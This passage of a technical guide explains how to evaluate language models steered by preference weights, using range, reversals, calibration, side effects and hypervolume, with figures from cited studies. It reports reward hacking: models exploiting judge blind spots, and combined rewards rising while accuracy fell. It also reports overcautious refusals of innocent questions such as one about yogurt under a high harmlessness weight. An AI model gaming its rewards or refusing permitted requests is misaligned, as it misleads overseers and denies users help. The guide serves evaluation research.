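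The number of prompts matters too. Karouzos and Aletras's test of rewriting comments to hide personal details used 111 comments and a yes-or-no privacy score, so one comment changes the average by 0.009. On Qwen3.5-9B, the privacy score of their method, LambdaMix, without the separate reward normalisation, varied by 0.117 across the weightings, or 13 comments. The score of the most responsive of the four other conditioned models varied by 0.018, or two comments.

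### Range, reversals, calibration and side effects

An objective's range is its highest average score across the tested weightings minus its lowest. The range should be near zero if a model ignores the weights, but random variation inflates it. If eleven independent averages each have a standard error of 0.05, their range will be about 0.16 even when the weights have no effect. To allow for this, a developer can shuffle the weight labels among the responses to each prompt many times and recalculate the range each time. The real range should be larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

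A wider range is not always better. On maths problems with constraints, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy had a range of 0.767 with HoE, which routes between specialist adapters, and 0.483 with LambdaMix. But HoE's extra range came from less accurate settings, and its hypervolume was lower (0.823 compared with 0.890).

A reversal is a drop in an objective's average score when its weight rises from one tested value to the next. It shows that raising the weight sometimes moves behaviour the wrong way. For helpfulness and harmlessness on Qwen3.5-9B, with ten steps per objective, Karouzos and Aletras counted one reversal in helpfulness and none in harmlessness with LambdaMix. With the weights in the prompt, they counted three in helpfulness and two in harmlessness. These counts are hard to interpret without the size of each drop, because they include any drop larger than a millionth. A model unaffected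 by the weights has no reversals if its responses are identical at every weight, and about five in ten steps if they vary at random.

Even an ideal model can have reversals if training includes a KL penalty. Suppose a prompt has two responses, A with rewards (1, 2) and B with rewards (0, 0), the reference model gives them equal probability, and β = 1. With all the weight on objective 2, A has a weighted reward of 2 and the best policy chooses it 88% of the time. With all the weight on objective 1, A's weighted reward is 1 and the best policy chooses it 73% of the time. The average score on objective 1 falls from 0.88 to 0.73 as its weight rises from 0 to 1. This happens because A scores higher on both objectives, so the weights only change how strongly training favours it.

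In an ideal model, the average of r₁ − r₂ never falls as w₁ rises, because its rate of change is the variance of r₁ − r₂ divided by β, which can't be negative. In the example, the average rises from −0.88 to −0.73. If a model's average, measured with the training rewards, falls by more than chance would explain, the model has not learned the weights properly.

Calibration is how closely the amount of change matches the request. If a model takes target scores, a developer can compare its scores with the targets. Weights that act as multipliers don't specify a score, so the developer has to compare the model with a specialist trained at the same weighting. Suppose the conditioned model and the specialist for equal weights both score 5 on helpfulness at that setting. If the specialist for 80% helpfulness scores 7 and the conditioned model scores 5.5 at the same weighting, the conditioned model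 makes only a quarter of the change it should.

Side effects are changes in traits that the request didn't mention. For example, a higher weight on helpfulness might make answers more formal. Comparing the conditioned model with the helpfulness specialist helps to locate the cause. If the specialist also writes more formally, the reward model probably gives formal answers higher scores. If only the conditioned model writes more formally, the cause is more likely to be how it learned to use the weights.

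### What hypervolume misses

Consider two models with scores between 0 and 1. The first is stuck at (0.8, 0.8) for every weighting. The second is steerable and can reach (0.9, 0.3), (0.7, 0.6), (0.6, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.9). From the reference point (0, 0), the stuck model has a hypervolume of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The steerable model's hypervolume is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.60.

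Lee and colleagues use three other measures: the average weighted reward across the tested weightings, the lowest weighted reward, and the gap between the highest and lowest. The table shows all of them for eleven evenly spaced weightings, on the assumption that the steerable model gives whichever of its four results has the best weighted score. The last column shows a faulty version that swaps the two weights.

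| Measure | Stuck | Steerable | Steerable, weights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average weighted score | 0.80 | 0.77 | about 0.45 |
| Lowest weighted score | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Gap between highest and lowest weighted scores | 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Range of each objective | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The stuck model looks better on every measure except range. It is better for users who want a balance, because (0.8, 0.8) has a higher weighted score than any result of the steerable model whenever the first weight is between 0.17 and 0.83. But a user who needs 0.9 on one objective can't get it from the stuck model. Lee and colleagues warn that the gap can be small because a model doesn't respond to the weights. Hypervolume also fails to detect the swapped weights, though the average weighted score and the reversals both reveal them.

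The reference point can make this problem worse. For helpfulness and harmlessness, Karouzos and Aletras rescale scores from −9 to 9 onto a range of 0 to 1 and measure hypervolume from (0, 0), far below the scores of most trained models. On Qwen3.5-9B, the prompted model's result at equal weights alone has a hypervolume of 0.762, or 98% of the total for all eleven settings, and the share for LambdaMix is 90%. The measure therefore depends mostly on how good one balanced setting is. Lee and colleagues place the reference point just below the worst scores of any method in the comparison, so adding one weak method can change every method's hypervolume.

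### The 2025 steerability study

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured calibration and side effects separately. They asked language models to rewrite texts and used fixed formulas to score each text on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary, and length. The formula for reading difficulty, for example, uses words per sentence and syllables per word. They rescaled each score so that the middle 95% of 8,303 source texts covered the range from 0 to 1. For length, that range corresponds to 78 to 1,509 words.

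A text is then a point in a four-dimensional "goal space". Each request asked for changes of 0.1 to 0.7 in three of the four dimensions, using phrases such as "slightly longer" or "much more formal". The main test paired each of 64 source texts with 32 requests. The texts were spread across the goal space, so unusual combinations such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as common ones.

If the source text is at z₀, the requested point is z* and the rewritten text is at ẑ, the steering error is the distance from ẑ to z*. Chang and colleagues split this error into two parts:

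miscalibration = error along the requested direction / ‖z* − z₀‖

orthogonality = error at right angles to it / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Suppose a text scores 0.3 on both reading difficulty and formality, and the user asks to raise difficulty to 0.7 and keep formality at 0.3. The model produces a text that scores 0.6 on both. It has made three quarters of the requested change in difficulty, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. It has also raised formality by 0.3. The text moved 0.42 in total, so orthogonality is 0.3 / 0.42 = 0.71. The single steering error of 0.32 doesn't show that most of the problem is the unrequested formality.

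#### Results for ordinary models

The test covered GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, o1-mini, o3-mini, several versions of Llama 3, Qwen3, and Llama models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing points at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, which corresponds to moving about 46 degrees away from the requested direction. Larger models were better calibrated, with miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Side effects remained severe in every model family.

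Requests that went against common patterns in text were harder to satisfy. Llama-3.3-70B's median error was 0.404 when users asked it to change reading difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when they asked for opposite directions, such as harder to read but less formal.

More detailed prompts improved calibration but did little to reduce side effects. Generating several responses and keeping the one with the lowest error worked better. With four attempts, Llama-3.1-8B reached an error of 0.404, below GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt. But each further doubling of attempts reduced the error by at most 0.031. The model could therefore produce good rewrites, but rarely did.

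#### What reinforcement learning fixed and left

Chang and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning. They used only reading difficulty and formality, and each request asked for one change. The table gives averages over 1,024 requests on new texts. These figures are not comparable with the medians above because the task is easier.

| Version | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
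|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce the whole error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Copying the source text gives a miscalibration of 1 and no side effects. The untrained model did this for 13.2% of requests, which made its side effects look smaller than they were. Training on the whole error removed the copying and greatly improved calibration, but orthogonality, the measure of side effects, rose slightly. Training on only miscalibration or only orthogonality made the other worse.

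The trained model also had similar side effects whether a request asked for changes in the same direction or in opposite directions. The difference in orthogonality between these two kinds of request fell from 0.114 to 0.005. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned to control the two traits independently. But the gap closed mostly because side effects increased on the easier, same-direction requests, where orthogonality rose from 0.216 to 0.322, although less copying may explain part of that increase. For opposite-direction requests, orthogonality fell from 0.330 to 0.317.

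When asked to make one news text less formal, the trained model added so many adverbs and interjections that the average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words. Formality fell as requested, but reading difficulty rose by 2.7 school grades as a side effect.

### Later evidence on side effects

The models in that study are now well behind the best available. Several 2026 studies test control in other ways, though most edit a model's activations instead of training it to follow weights. These studies are more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting how well a conditioned model will perform.

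In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how changing each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open-weight models. Side effects were common and often asymmetric, so changing behaviour A could affect B even when changing B had little effect on A. A developer therefore has to vary each objective in turn. The size of the side effects depended mainly on which behaviour was the target, and the researchers could largely predict the direction of the effects before making any change.

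*When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) used a language-model judge and a human annotator, and reports unintended changes in 15 aspects of how a text is organised and expressed. A second edit to the activations corrected six of these aspects 78% of the time and preserved the intended behaviour 93% of the time. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) groups side effects into language quality, general abilities, and safety and reliability, and tests instruction following separately. These groups are a reasonable starting list of what to check in a model that takes preference weights.

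More specific requests also seem harder to meet. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), existing steering methods did worse as the requested behaviour became more specific. That study tested one concept at a time in single-turn conversations, so it doesn't show how models handle several objectives at once.

### Why reward scores can mislead

Many tests use the same scorer as training. In the rewriting task of Karouzos and Aletras, Qwen3-8B judged whether a comment still revealed personal details, both during training and in the final test. If Qwen3-8B regularly misses a certain kind of clue, the model being trained can learn to leave such clues in, and its rewrites will still pass the test. This is a form of reward over-optimisation, in which a model's score keeps improving after the score has stopped reflecting what people want.

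The risk from reward model errors is greatest at extreme weightings. If the two reward models make errors e₁ and e₂, the weighted reward has an error of w₁e₁ + w₂e₂. When the errors are independent and have equal variance, the variance of the combined error is w₁² + w₂² times that of one reward model. This factor is 1 at (1, 0), 0.68 at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.5 at equal weights. At (1, 0), the second reward also can't lower the score of a strange response that the first one overrates. For this reason, Wang and colleagues gave 10% of the weight to overlap with a human-written summary in an experiment on factual consistency in summaries.

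#### Evidence from other scorers and judges

Lee and colleagues rescored their models' existing responses with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO still had the best trade-offs on helpfulness and harmlessness. Rewards-in-Context, which trains a model to produce responses with requested reward scores, fell far behind the methods based on reinforcement learning. It had apparently learned features of the training reward models more than the qualities they were meant to measure.

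The new scorers also exposed a fault in every method trained on the HH-RLHF dataset. With most of the weight on harmlessness, the models refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model gave these refusals high scores, but the new one gave them low scores. Raising the harmlessness weight above a certain level therefore lowered the new scorers' ratings for both helpfulness and harmlessness. If only the original reward model had been used, the refusals would have looked like successful steering. The fault didn't appear on BeaverTails, where the prompts are mostly dangerous and refusing is often right, so test prompts should include everyday questions.

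A second reward model may share the first one's errors if both learned from similar data, so it is not a complete safeguard. Wang and colleagues instead had a general language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, judge summaries on conciseness or quality, whichever had more weight. They ran each comparison in both orders, since judges can favour whichever text comes first. To win on an article, a method had to win both the conciseness and quality comparisons, or win one while the judge gave inconsistent answers on the other. A model that always writes short summaries would struggle to win this test, because their brevity would tend to make them lose on quality. Wang and colleagues still recommend human evaluation for new applications.

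Automatic formulas need checking as well. Chang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B compare original and rewritten texts on the four traits in their study. It agreed with the formulas 84% of the time on length, 73% on reading difficulty and formality, and 67% on variety of vocabulary. Some of the disagreement may come from errors by the small judge model, but a model trained on these formulas could improve its scores in ways readers wouldn't notice.

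#### Over-optimising several rewards together

Training on several rewards can fail even if each reward is accurate. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes mathematics training with fixed weights in which the combined reward rose while the share of correct answers fell. The format and length rewards had risen to near their maximum, which offset the lost accuracy. This resembles the cross-objective interference that Lu and Jiang found. Plotting each reward separately would reveal the drop in accuracy that the combined score masks.

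*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that all the training rewards together may still leave out something that matters, so a model can be Pareto optimal across them and yet give worse answers. No sweep of the training rewards can detect this, so the test needs at least one measure of success from outside training, such as whether users solved their problem.

### From symptoms to causes

The same symptom can have several causes, and comparisons with specialists often separate them.

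| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Flat response | The objectives barely conflict | Specialists at different weightings also score alike |
| Flat response | The model ignores its weights | Specialists differ clearly, but the conditioned model's settings do not |
| Flat response | The KL penalty is too strong | Specialists trained with a smaller β differ more |
| Sudden switch | The KL penalty is too weak | Single prompts switch within a narrow range of weights, and switch more gradually after training with a larger β |
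| Sudden switch | Training covered too few weightings | The model behaves well at weightings from training but jumps between them |
| Reversal | Chance | The drop disappears with more prompts or other seeds |
| Reversal | The rewards agree and the KL penalty limits training | The difference r₁ − r₂ still rises with w₁ |
| Reversal | A reward model is faulty | The drop appears with one scorer but not another, and people reading the responses side with one of them |
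| Drift in unrequested traits | A reward favours the trait | The specialist for that objective drifts in the same way |
| Drift in unrequested traits | The model learned to link the trait to the weights | The conditioned model drifts, but the specialists do not |
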